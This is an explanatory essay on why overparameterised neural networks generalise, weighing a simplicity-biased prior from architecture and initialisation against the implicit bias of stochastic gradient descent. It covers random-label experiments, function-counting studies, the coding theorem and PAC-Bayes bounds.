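# Why overparameterised neural networks generalise: architecture and initialisation versus stochastic gradient descent

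## The puzzle of overparameterised networks and the two candidate explanations

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It passes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through layers of multiplications and additions that use these weights, and produces an output, such as the label "frog". The layout of the layers, called the architecture, stays fixed while training changes the weights. Most modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit their training data exactly. Such a network can fit the data in countless ways, most of which give bad predictions on new inputs. Trained networks nevertheless tend to predict well, and there is no agreed explanation of why. One candidate explanation is the architecture together with the random weights from which training starts, and the other is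 the training algorithm.

Training works as follows. A loss function turns the network's mistakes on the training examples into a single number, L(θ), where θ stands for the whole list of weights. Starting from random weights θ_0 (the initialisation), gradient descent works out in which direction the loss rises fastest and takes a small step the opposite way:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η ∇L(θ_{t−1})

Here ∇L is the gradient, the direction of steepest rise, and η is the step size, or learning rate. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, which takes less computation but makes the path noisy. The training error is the share of training examples that the trained network gets wrong, and the test error is the same share for examples held back from training. A network is called interpolating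 if it has no training error, and it generalises if its test error is low.

The usual worry about too many parameters is overfitting. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, illustrates it with points from a degree-3 polynomial with a little noise added. A degree-8 polynomial fits these points more closely than a degree-3 one but predicts new points worse, because it also fits the noise. By that reasoning, a network with a million more weights than it needs should generalise very badly.

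### The random-label experiment

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known demonstration that this reasoning is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. A picture of a cat was then as likely to be labelled "truck" as "cat", so there was no relationship between images and labels to learn. They trained standard image networks with SGD on both the original and the randomised data, using the same settings.

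| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 52.39% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 50.51% | 10.61% |

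All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. Guessing among ten classes scores about 10%, so the results in the last column are expected. Surprisingly, the third column shows that the networks fitted random labels almost as well as true ones, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million random labels without being tuned for the task. When Zhang and colleagues scrambled only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with that fraction until it reached the 90% expected from guessing.

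They also checked whether explicit regularisation could explain the generalisation. This means any deliberate device against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights (weight decay) or training on randomly cropped copies of the images. Inception scored 89.05% on the test images with both devices on and 85.75% with both off, so they helped only a little.

### Why capacity bounds give no useful number

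Classical learning theory explains good test error by the limited capacity of the set of functions from which the learner chooses. If the set is too poor to fit arbitrary data, then a function from it that does fit the data has probably caught something real. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of points to which the set can give every possible yes/no labelling. Another is Rademacher complexity, which comes very close to being the random-label experiment in symbols:

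R_n(H) = E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ_i σ_i h(x_i) ]

H is the set of functions, x_1 to x_n are the training inputs, and each σ_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. R_n(H) measures how well, on average, the best function in H can match random labels. A value near 0 means that H cannot fit noise, and a value of 1 means that it can fit any noise. The theory bounds the gap between training and test error by a quantity that grows with R_n(H). Since their networks fitted random labels perfectly, Zhang and colleagues expected R_n(H) to be about 1, and the resulting bound then allows any test error. The VC dimension gives no useful bound either. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can produce every labelling of n inputs with d numbers each. For all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 numbers per image, that is 123,072 weights, less than a tenth of what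 the small Inception network has.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* why SGD cannot be limited to a small, well-behaved subset of the functions the architecture can express. SGD fitted the random labels, whereas such a limit would have left training error. Good generalisation must therefore come from a preference among functions that all fit the data, rather than from a fixed restriction on what the network can learn. This preference leads to a good function when the data contain a pattern, but still lets the network fit data that contain none.

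None of this refutes the classical theorems, which state when a guarantee holds for every possible source of data. A learner without such a guarantee may still do well on the data it encounters. But a decade after the experiment, Sterkenburg and colleagues still treat the explanation as an open problem.

### Inductive bias, and how much of it a network needs

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it end at one function rather than another when both fit the training data. Every learner has one, since the data alone cannot decide between such functions. This bias is strong in neural networks. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, studied two-class problems with a test set of 100 images. There are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, ways to label those images, and an overparameterised network could produce any of them while fitting the training data perfectly.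 Only about 10^−23 per cent of these labellings contain three mistakes or fewer. A learner that chose among them uniformly at random would get around half the images wrong, whereas the trained networks typically got about two wrong.

SGD can also reach the bad solutions. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, used SGD to fit small networks to 11 training examples, with the loss "poisoned" to make the networks fail on five test examples. SGD found networks that fitted the training examples but failed on the test examples, which it does not do with an ordinary loss.

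### From weights to functions

To ask where the bias comes from, we have to separate the weights from the function they produce. Mingard and colleagues provide the standard vocabulary. The parameter-function map M sends each setting of the weights θ to the function f_θ that the network computes. Many settings give the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others. In practice, a "function" here is a list of labels on a fixed, finite set of inputs, the training and test examples. Two networks that agree on all of these inputs count as the same function, even if they give different labels on other inputs.

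Suppose someone draws the weights at random from a distribution P_par(θ), usually a bell curve for each weight, and does no training. The probability that the network computes f is the prior:

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] P_par(θ) dθ

The indicator 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the integral adds up the share of weight space that belongs to f. Now let S be the training set and C(S) the set of functions that make no error on it. The probability that a random network happens to fit S is the sum of their priors:

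P(S) = Σ P(f), over all f in C(S)

Someone who draws weights at random, throws away every draw that fails to fit S and keeps the first that succeeds is using guess and check. The probability of ending at f in this way is the Bayesian posterior:

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 if it does not

The data rule out the functions that don't fit. P(S) is the same for every f, so the remaining functions have the same relative probabilities in the posterior as in the prior.

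Real training does not work by guess and check. It starts at random weights θ_0 and moves to final weights θ_T. The optimiser probability is the chance that this process ends at f:

P_OPT(f|S) = ∫∫ 1[M(θ_T) = f] P_OPT(θ_T|θ_0, S) P_par(θ_0) dθ_0 dθ_T

The middle factor describes where the algorithm stops, given the starting weights and the training data. Mingard and colleagues stop training after the first pass through the data that leaves no training error. The last factor is the distribution of starting weights, which may differ slightly from the one used to define the prior. When the algorithm is SGD, the resulting probability is usually written P_SGD(f|S).

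Suppose, for example, that only three functions fit the training data, with prior masses of 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001. Together they make P(S) = 0.1, so one random draw in ten fits the data. Dividing each prior mass by 0.1 gives posteriors of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. An optimiser that reached the three functions in about those proportions would add nothing to random sampling, however complicated its path. An optimiser that reached the second function half the time would find it more than five times as often as its share of weight space warrants, and that excess would be the optimiser's own bias.

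Such a bias does not necessarily improve generalisation. If the first function has the lowest test error, the optimiser in the example makes it worse. The formulas don't include test error, and a function with a large prior is easy to find but can still have high test error.

### The two explanations

On the architecture side, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chris Mingard, Ard Louis and their co-authors at Oxford argue that the prior P(f) is heavily skewed towards simple functions before any training. If most real data have simple patterns, the simple functions that fit will also be the ones that generalise, and almost any fitting method will find them. Mingard and colleagues compared P_SGD with P_B and concluded that most of the bias comes from the prior and that SGD only makes corrections to it.

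Ping-yeh Chiang, Tom Goldstein and their co-authors arrived at a similar position from the geometry of the loss. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) quotes their volume hypothesis as "good hypothesis classes occupying larger volumes" of the weight space than bad ones. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) object that an explanation should not stop at volume. Whether a function generalises depends on data outside the training set, so the fact that good functions occupy larger volumes cannot be a property of the network alone. They treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of a skew towards simple functions, which can be such a property. The objection seems right, and it means that proponents of the architecture explanation must show both that the skew exists and that it suits the data.

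The gradient-descent explanation is the older one and, according to Pakman and colleagues, still the prevailing view. In 2015 Behnam Neyshabur, Nathan Srebro and a co-author noticed that test error kept falling as they enlarged networks beyond the size needed for zero training error. As Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, they suggested that training implicitly favoured solutions with small weights. Researchers now use the term implicit bias for any such preference that comes from the algorithm and not from the loss. Daniel Soudry, Srebro and others proved in 2018 that, for a simple linear classifier, gradient descent finds the solution with the widest margin between the classes. A year later, Sanjeev Arora and co-authors argued that explicit penalties alone cannot capture the effect of gradient training. In a survey of this work, Vardi describes the common belief that gradient methods generalise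 because of their implicit bias, and sees the problem as working out what that bias is in each setting.

Both sides accept that the architecture and the optimiser matter. They disagree about whether P_OPT(f|S) would still favour functions that generalise if P_B(f|S) did not.

Part of the disagreement also comes from conflating two questions that Mingard and colleagues separate: why overparameterised networks generalise at all, when nearly all the functions that fit the training data predict poorly on new data, and why one tuned network generalises better than another. Work on batch size, for instance, has found that small batches improve test accuracy by up to five percentage points. That gain matters a great deal in practice, but it concerns the second question, because the networks being compared already generalise well. Mingard and colleagues add that plain gradient descent, which lacks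 the noise of random batches, does about as well as SGD relative to the large differences at issue in the first question. If training is the main source of the bias towards functions that generalise, most of that bias must therefore come from following the gradient, and little from the noise.

### What would count as evidence

The obvious experiment is to keep the architecture and replace the optimiser. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* describes an early version, which trained one image network, VGG13, with 11 gradient methods and 2 others. Every method produced a network that generalised far better than a linear model. This suggests that the choice of optimiser matters little, but the 11 gradient methods could share a bias because they all descend the same loss surface. Guess and check is a cleaner substitute because it uses no gradients. Chiang and colleagues reported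 that it matched SGD's test accuracy on small training sets. Later experiments have produced conflicting results, and Pakman and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the size of the training set.

The reverse experiment keeps the optimiser and changes the architecture. In the table above, with SGD throughout, switching from the fully connected network with one hidden layer to Inception raises test accuracy from 50.51% to 85.75%. This gain fits both explanations, because a new architecture changes both the prior and the loss surface on which gradient descent moves. Vardi illustrates the second effect with two kinds of network that can compute only linear functions. Gradient descent leads to the ordinary widest-margin solution in fully connected networks and to a solution with few non-zero coefficients in networks with diagonal weight matrices. A better test score after a change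 of architecture therefore can't separate the two explanations unless someone also measures what random drawing would have produced with the new architecture.

Guess and check needs 1/P(S) draws on average. That is ten in the toy case, but P(S) shrinks rapidly as the training set grows, so the number of draws rises rapidly. The guess-and-check experiments that Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein published in 2024 used at most 32 training examples.

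## Which functions a randomly initialised network computes

The architecture explanation depends on the prior P(f) being heavily skewed towards simple functions. Researchers can check this without training a network, by sampling random weights and counting how often each function appears. There are too many possible photographs to list a network's output for each one, so the clearest experiment uses seven-bit inputs.

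### Counting functions on seven bits

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons each and one output. The inputs and the output are all 0 or 1. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the threshold term, and applies an activation function to the sum. These neurons use ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The network has about 2,000 adjustable weights and threshold terms in all.

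Seven bits have 2^7 = 128 possible combinations. Writing down the network's answer to each, in numerical order, gives a string of 128 zeros and ones that specifies the function. There are 2^128 such strings, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that their network can produce almost all of them.

They drew the weights at random, ran the network on all 128 inputs and recorded the output string. They repeated this 10^10 times for one distribution of weights and 10^7 times for several others. The share of draws that give a function f estimates P(f). Some functions came up many times and others only once, whereas if all functions were equally likely, 10^10 draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. The estimated probabilities covered as many orders of magnitude as the sample size allowed, and choosing a normal or a uniform distribution for the weights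 made little difference.

Valle Pérez and colleagues then ranked the functions from most to least common. A simple formula, known as Zipf's law, fits the ranking without any adjustable constants:

P(r) = 1 / (r ln N)

Here r is the rank and N = 2^128 is the number of possible functions. The formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and the rarest about 3 × 10^−41, hence their estimate of a range of 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation. The experiment covers ten orders of magnitude at most, because a sample of 10^10 draws is too small to estimate probabilities far below 10^−10.

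To find out which functions were the common ones, they needed a measure of complexity. They chose Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity, which comes from a method of compressing files. The algorithm reads a string from one end and cuts it into "words", starting a new word each time it can no longer copy from what it has already read. A repetitive string needs few words. For a string x of length n, the score is

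K_LZ(x) = log2(n) × [words in x read forwards + words in x read backwards] / 2

except that a string of all zeros or all ones scores just log2(n). With 128 bits, each word therefore adds seven to the score, and the two constant functions score seven in total.

In Valle Pérez and colleagues' sample of 10^8 draws, every function with a high probability had a low LZ complexity. Complex functions also appeared, but each was rare. Their plot omits functions that appeared only once, since a single appearance gives an estimate of 10^−8 even if the true probability is much smaller. They found a similar pattern when they measured complexity by the size of a minimised logical formula for the function, or by how often changing one or two input bits changes the output. This agreement matters because there is no standard measure of simplicity. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing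 Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, still describe a broadly applicable one as elusive.

A seven-bit network is tiny, so they also tested a four-layer convolutional network, the type usually used for images, on 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. They drew 250 sets of weights and compared the probability of each resulting labelling with its complexity. The two again correlated strongly, but this time they estimated the probabilities using an approximation for very wide networks instead of counting.

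### The coding theorem and the simplicity bound

Valle Pérez and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints x and stops. The string 0101…01 has low complexity at any length, because a program can print "01" in a loop. A string of 128 coin flips usually has a complexity of about 128 bits, because a program can do little better than include the whole string.

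Suppose someone chooses a program by flipping a coin for each bit. Any particular program of k bits has probability 2^−k, so outputs that have a short program come up often. According to the coding theorem of Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin, the probability of the output x is 2^−K(x), up to a constant factor, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x.

A neural network is not a general-purpose computer, so the coding theorem doesn't apply to it directly. In 2018 Kamaludin Dingle, Camargo and Louis published a weaker version for input-output maps in general. In our case the inputs to the map are settings of the weights and the outputs are functions. The idea is that a probable output must have a short description. Anyone who knows the map can work out the probability of every output and give each one a code word, with the shortest words going to the most probable outputs.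 The output x then needs a code word of about log2(1/P(x)) bits. The code word and a description of the map together make a program for x, so K(x) cannot be much larger than their combined length:

K(x) ≤ K(map) + K(n) + log2(1/P(x)) + constant

Here n measures the size of the input space, which contains 2^n inputs. If the map is simple, K(map) and K(n) are small compared with K(x) for a typical output. Rearranging, and replacing K with an approximation K̃ that a computer can calculate, gives the simplicity bound:

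P(f) ≤ 2^(−a K̃(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function f. With a = 1 and b = 0, a function with 20 bits of complexity has a probability of at most about one in a million, and a function with 40 bits has a probability of at most about one in a trillion.

Valle Pérez and colleagues list five conditions for a map to show this kind of bias:

- The map must be simple. For a network, the description is "read in the weights, fill in the architecture, evaluate it on every input". Its length grows only with the logarithm of the number of input bits, whereas a typical function of n bits takes 2^n bits to describe.
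- There must be many more inputs than outputs, so that some outputs can have far more inputs than others.
- There must be many possible outputs, because the argument ignores effects that matter in small systems.
- The map must be nonlinear, since linear maps show no such bias.
- The map must not produce mainly pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π. These have a short program, but LZ complexity and similar measures mistake them for complex strings.

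They argue that neural networks meet the first four conditions and call the last one the least understood. As evidence that networks meet it, they report that they never found a function with both high probability and high LZ complexity.

The bound implies that any bias in the networks must be towards simplicity, but not that a bias exists. A prior that gave each of the 2^128 functions the same probability could also satisfy it, with the simple functions far below their limit. The evidence that a bias exists comes from the counting experiment.

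The theorem also does not fully justify how it is used, because no algorithm can calculate K for every string and researchers use LZ complexity instead. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that the theorem has been proved only for the true K, and only when K is large. Nobody fully understands why LZ complexity works so well for small systems. Mingard and colleagues add that the predicted probability depends mainly on the function and only weakly on the network, so the bound may miss differences between architectures.

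The bound is only an upper limit on a function's probability, so a simple function can still be extremely rare. Dingle and co-authors showed that the probabilities of randomly sampled outputs usually lie close to the limit, but a simple function far below its limit would hardly ever appear in such a sample.

### Functions that ignore small changes

Parity outputs 1 when the number of ones in the input is odd and 0 when it is even. A very short program can compute it, yet random networks almost never do. Two theorems proved in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018) explain why. They apply to wide ReLU networks that sort strings of n bits into two classes.

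The theorems concern how many input bits must change before the label changes. For any input string, the nearest string with the opposite label is on average at least √(n / (2π ln n)) bit flips away. If the bits are instead flipped one by one in random order, the average number of flips before the label changes grows in proportion to n. For a function chosen uniformly from all possible functions, these averages are one flip and two flips, however long the string is. For an image of 28 by 28 black or white pixels, n = 784, so changing a random network's label takes about 4 well-chosen flips or, based on the simulations of De Palma and colleagues, about 260 random ones.

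The proofs use the fact that as a random network gets wider, its outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, because each output is a sum of many independent random terms. This limit is called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). In this limit, the relationship between the outputs on two inputs is fully described by their correlation. In a ReLU network, outputs on similar inputs correlate so strongly that flipping one of the n input bits changes the output by a random amount with a variance of at most about 4Q/n, where Q is the variance of the output itself.

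This is enough to derive a rough version of both results. After h random flips the variances add up to 4hQ/n, which reaches Q when h is about n/4. The change must be this large to reverse the sign of a typical output, and with it the label. In simulations the figure is closer to n/3. Choosing the most effective bit each time takes fewer flips, because the largest of n random changes is about √(2 ln n) times the standard deviation. That gives √(n / (8 ln n)) flips, or 0.354 × √(n / ln n). The full proof gives 0.399 instead of 0.354, and De Palma and colleagues measured 0.405 in random networks with two hidden layers.

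These results apply to long strings, and the simulations match them from about 100 bits upwards. At 50 bits, an exhaustive search found that flipping a single bit could change the label of 45.4% of inputs. The property can also persist after training. De Palma and colleagues trained 400 networks to tell odd from even numbers in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested them on random strings of 784 bits. The nearest string with the opposite label was still about as far away as the theorem predicts for untrained networks.

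Parity is as sensitive to its input as a function can be, since flipping any single bit changes the label. De Palma and colleagues conclude that the probability of a random network computing it is exponentially small in n. Random networks therefore favour functions whose output rarely changes when the input changes slightly, rather than simple functions in general.

### Does the bias only favour near-constant functions?

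The function least sensitive to its input is one that gives every input the same output. One could therefore object that random networks may just tend to give nearly every input the same label, which would do little to help a network tell cats from trucks.

Mingard and colleagues studied this tendency in the perceptron, which is a single neuron with no hidden layers. Without a threshold term, it outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its n input bits is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Let T be the number of inputs, out of 2^n, that get the label 1. They proved that T is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2^n − 1:

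P(T = t) = 2^−n for 0 ≤ t < 2^n

The only requirement is that each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, independently of the rest. An example with two input bits shows how the proof works. Suppose the weights have sizes 1 and 2 and random signs. The input 00 always has the sum 0, so it gets the label 0. The other inputs are 10, 01 and 11. With weights +1 and +2, all three have positive sums, so T = 3. With −1 and +2, the sums are −1, 2 and 1, so T = 2. With +1 and −2, only 10 has a positive sum, so T = 1. With −1 and −2, none does, so T = 0. The four choices of signs are equally likely and each gives a different T, so all four values of T are equally likely. Mingard and colleagues showed that the same holds for any number of input bits and almost any sizes of the weights.

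A uniform T may sound like the absence of a bias, but there are far fewer functions with an extreme T than with a middling one. With seven inputs, only one function has T = 0, and it gets a probability of 1/128 to itself. The perceptron can compute seven functions with T = 1, which share another 1/128. At T = 64, a much larger number of functions share the same amount. An individual near-constant function is therefore much more likely, on average, than an individual balanced one. Mingard and colleagues express this as a bias towards low entropy, where the entropy of a function with a fraction p of ones is

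H = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

It is 0 for a constant function and 1 for a function that gives half the inputs each label.

Depth makes this bias stronger. Mingard and colleagues proved that, for infinitely wide layers, adding another ReLU layer never raises the average entropy. The proof covers networks with no threshold terms or with large ones, and for small threshold terms it applies once the network has enough layers. The reason is that each ReLU layer makes the internal signals from two different inputs more alike. Without threshold terms, a correlation ρ between the signals becomes

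ρ_new = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π, where θ = arccos ρ

Two inputs with a correlation of 0 reach a correlation of 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. The chance that they get the same label, 1 − θ/π, rises from 50% to about 60%, 66% and 71%. In a very deep network, nearly all the probability goes to the two constant functions. This effect of depth requires the nonlinearity, because a deep network with purely linear layers has the same distribution of T as a perceptron.

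The objection is therefore partly right, since much of the skew does favour lopsided functions. But functions with the same T are equally far from constant, so they should have similar probabilities if this were the only bias. Mingard and colleagues found that their probabilities differ. Among the perceptron functions with T = 64, the seven most common were the ones that simply copy one of the seven input bits, which are about as simple as a balanced function can be. The most common functions with T = 64 were also more common than the most common ones with T = 47, even though a function with 47 ones is closer to constant.

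This second bias is less robust. The distribution of T is the same for all symmetric weight distributions, but the preference among functions with equal T was weaker for uniform weights than for bell-curve weights. The bias towards lopsided functions disappears for a perceptron without a threshold term if the inputs are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. The perceptron then always gives opposite inputs opposite labels, so T is exactly half. Adding ReLU layers or a threshold term brings the bias back.

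The bias towards constant functions may even be a drawback in practice. Mingard and colleagues cite work showing that batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network, makes constant functions less likely. They suggest this could be one reason batch normalisation improves test accuracy on data with balanced classes.

### How the bias depends on the design of the network

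Most of these results are for ReLU networks. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, asked which components produce the bias. They drew random networks with two inputs, evaluated each one on a regular grid of points and treated the outputs as a greyscale picture. To score its complexity, they split the picture into waves of different frequencies and took the average frequency, weighted by the strength f̃(k) of each wave:

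C(f) = Σ k f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k), for k = 1 to K

A smooth picture gets a low score and a noisy one gets a high score. Scores based on LZ complexity and on the order of the polynomials needed to reproduce the pictures agreed closely with this one.

Almost all random ReLU networks had low scores. The sum starts at k = 1, which leaves out the constant part of the function, so a low score means that the remaining variation is smooth. This is further evidence against the near-constant objection. The table gives the effect of other design choices.

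| Component | What it does | Effect on random functions |
|---|---|---|
| GELU, Swish, SELU | Replace ReLU with a similar curve | Complexity stays low, but rises slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian, sine | Replace ReLU with an S-curve, a bell curve or a wave | Complexity rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Width | Adds neurons to each layer | None |
| Layer normalisation | Rescales each layer's signals to mean 0 and variance 1 | Weight size no longer matters |
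| Residual connections | Add a layer's input to its output | Complexity is very low at any depth |
| Gating | Multiplies one set of signals by another | Complexity rises with depth and weight size, even with ReLU |

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's weights and bias by ten makes its output ten times as large but doesn't change its shape. Multiplying a tanh neuron's weights by ten turns its gentle slope into something close to a sudden step. Residual connections let the signal bypass the nonlinear part of each layer, so the effects of stacking many layers don't build up.

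For ReLU networks, Teney and colleagues found that depth had no effect on the score, whereas Mingard and colleagues proved that greater depth lowers the entropy of the labels. These results are compatible because the labels can become more lopsided with depth while the output that determines them stays equally smooth.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. Its only hidden layer consists of sine waves with fixed frequencies, and its adjustable values set each wave's strength and starting point. With random values, it computes functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network like any other, but the trained network is practically useless on new data. Guess and check also generalises poorly with this network, although it worked for Chiang and colleagues on an ordinary one. So an optimiser does not guarantee generalisation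 when the prior has no skew. However, changing the architecture also changes the loss surface.

A skew towards simplicity is not always useful. On arithmetic tasks with rapidly alternating labels, ReLU networks fitted the training data but failed on new examples, while some networks with other activation functions succeeded after Teney and colleagues tuned the size of the networks' signals.

### Order and chaos in tanh networks

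The correlation between the signals from two inputs also explains the behaviour of tanh networks. A deep tanh network is in one of two regimes, depending on the variance of its weights and threshold terms. In the ordered regime, the signals from any two inputs become more alike with each layer until they are perfectly correlated. In the chaotic regime, which occurs when the weights are large compared with the threshold terms, the signals become less alike until they are uncorrelated, even if the inputs were nearly identical.

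Greg Yang and Hadi Salman reported in 2019 that the prior of one such network lost its bias as they added layers. The network used the error function, an S-curve much like tanh, as its activation function, with a weight scale of 4 and no threshold terms. Mingard and colleagues attributed this result to the chaotic regime. When the signals from different inputs are uncorrelated, knowing one input's label doesn't help predict another's, so all combinations of labels are equally likely, except that opposite inputs still get opposite labels because the activation function is symmetric.

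They confirmed this with tanh networks on seven-bit inputs. In the chaotic regime, adding layers shrank the differences in probability between functions. In the ordered regime, the bias remained and the constant functions became more and more probable. Neither extreme is a useful prior, because a very deep chaotic network is equally likely to compute any function and a very deep ordered one computes almost nothing but constants. ReLU networks don't appear to have a chaotic regime, but they also become more likely to compute constant functions as they get deeper.

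This also limits the theorems on bit flips. De Palma and colleagues proved that the distance to the nearest string with the opposite label grows as √(n / ln n) for any activation function. But for tanh, the constant in front of this expression can shrink exponentially with the number of layers. In a deep chaotic network, the strings would have to be very long before the guaranteed distance exceeded one or two flips.

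### Random transformers

Modern language models are transformers. Their layer normalisation, residual connections and GELU activations lower the complexity of the functions a randomly initialised network computes. Attention, which relates the words of a text to one another, should raise it because it multiplies signals together.

Teney and colleagues tested an untrained copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They drew random weights from the model's usual starting distribution, gave it one random token (a word or piece of a word) and had it generate 100 more, always choosing the most likely token. They repeated this 1,000 times for each version of the architecture and averaged the LZ complexity of the sequences. The standard design produced fairly simple, repetitive sequences. Replacing its GELU activation function with ReLU made them even simpler, while tanh and sine made them more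 complex. Adding layers magnified these differences.

This is weaker evidence than the count of Boolean functions, because one sequence shows very little about what a network would do on other inputs. Always choosing the most likely token may also encourage repetition in any network. But Teney and colleagues generated the sequences in the same way for every version, so this choice cannot explain why the versions differ. The differences are also in much the same direction as in the small networks.

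## From a simple prior to low test error

The architecture explanation needs two more assumptions to get from a prior that favours simple functions to low test error. The target function, which gives the true labels, must be simple in the same sense as the functions the prior favours. Training must also find functions roughly in proportion to their prior probability. If both hold, a theorem from the 1990s gives an upper bound on test error based on P(S), the probability that a random network fits the training data.

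### Why a large P(S) means a low test error

A function that mislabels a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. For an error of 20% and 100 examples, that is 0.8^100, or about 2 × 10^−10. An overparameterised network can compute so many functions with an error of 20% or more that some always fit the examples, but their share of the posterior depends on their total prior probability. All the functions with that much error have a total prior probability of at most 1, so on average the ones that fit have a total of at most 2 × 10^−10. If P(S), the prior probability of fitting the training set, is 10^−4, they make up only about two millionths of the posterior. If P(S) is 10^−10, the argument gives no useful bound, because the calculated limit on their share is greater than 1.

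PAC-Bayes theorems make this precise (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). David McAllester proved the first ones, and Valle Pérez and colleagues use a tighter version by John Langford and Matthias Seeger. Let P be any prior chosen without looking at the training data, and Q the distribution over functions with which the learner ends up. For a learner that makes no training errors, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

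−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

Here ε is the average test error of functions drawn from Q, and the test inputs must come from the same source as the training inputs. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(f)/P(f)) over functions drawn from Q. For guess and check, Q is the Bayesian posterior, P(f)/P(S). The ratio Q(f)/P(f) is then 1/P(S) for every function that fits, and the theorem becomes

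−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, −ln P(S) is 1,000 and δ is 0.05. Then ln(2m/δ) is 12.9, the right-hand side is 1,012.9/9,999 = 0.1013, and ε is at most 1 − e^−0.1013, or about 9.6%. The number of weights does not appear in the formula. P(S) here is e^−1000, or about 10^−434, which is tiny but far larger than the roughly 10^−3010 it would be under a prior that gave all 2^10,000 labellings of the training set the same probability. With that prior, the bound would be about 50%, no better than guessing between two classes.

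The first assumption gives a lower bound on P(S). The target always fits the training data, so P(S) is at least as large as the target's prior probability. If that probability is 2^−K for a target of complexity K bits, then ln(1/P(S)) is at most 0.69K. A target of about 1,440 bits is therefore simple enough for the 9.6% bound. A complicated target can have such a small prior probability that this reasoning gives no useful bound.

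The second assumption, made by Valle Pérez and colleagues, is that SGD samples the weights that fit the data "close to uniformly". This need not hold exactly for the bound to be useful. For any Q that contains only functions that fit the data, KL(Q‖P) equals ln(1/P(S)) plus the divergence between Q and the posterior. If SGD never found a function more than a thousand times as often as the posterior predicts, this divergence would add at most ln 1,000 = 6.9 to the numerator, and the bound in the example would rise from 9.6% to 9.7%. A much larger departure from the posterior could make the bound useless, although SGD might still generalise well for reasons specific to the optimiser.

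### Calculating P(S) with a Gaussian process

A probability of 10^−434 is too small to estimate by sampling random networks, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP), the wide-network limit in which the central limit theorem makes a random network's outputs jointly Gaussian.

Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons. Its outputs on two different images use the same random weights and are therefore correlated. Their covariance is

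K(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(x) φ(x′)]

where φ(x) is the signal of one random neuron on input x, E is the average over that neuron's incoming weights, σ_w²/n is the variance of each outgoing weight and σ_b² is the variance of the threshold term. This function K is called the kernel. Adding a layer means applying the same step to the previous layer's kernel, and similar calculations work for convolutional networks. The kernel depends on the architecture and the variances, but not on the labels.

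With two classes, the sign of the output decides the label, so P(S) is the probability that m correlated Gaussian numbers all have the right sign. Suppose the outputs on two photographs have a correlation of 0.9. The probability that both get the label 1 is 43%, and the probability that the first gets 1 and the second 0 is 7%. If all four combinations were equally likely, each would have a probability of 25%. P(S) is therefore large when images that the architecture treats as similar tend to share a label.

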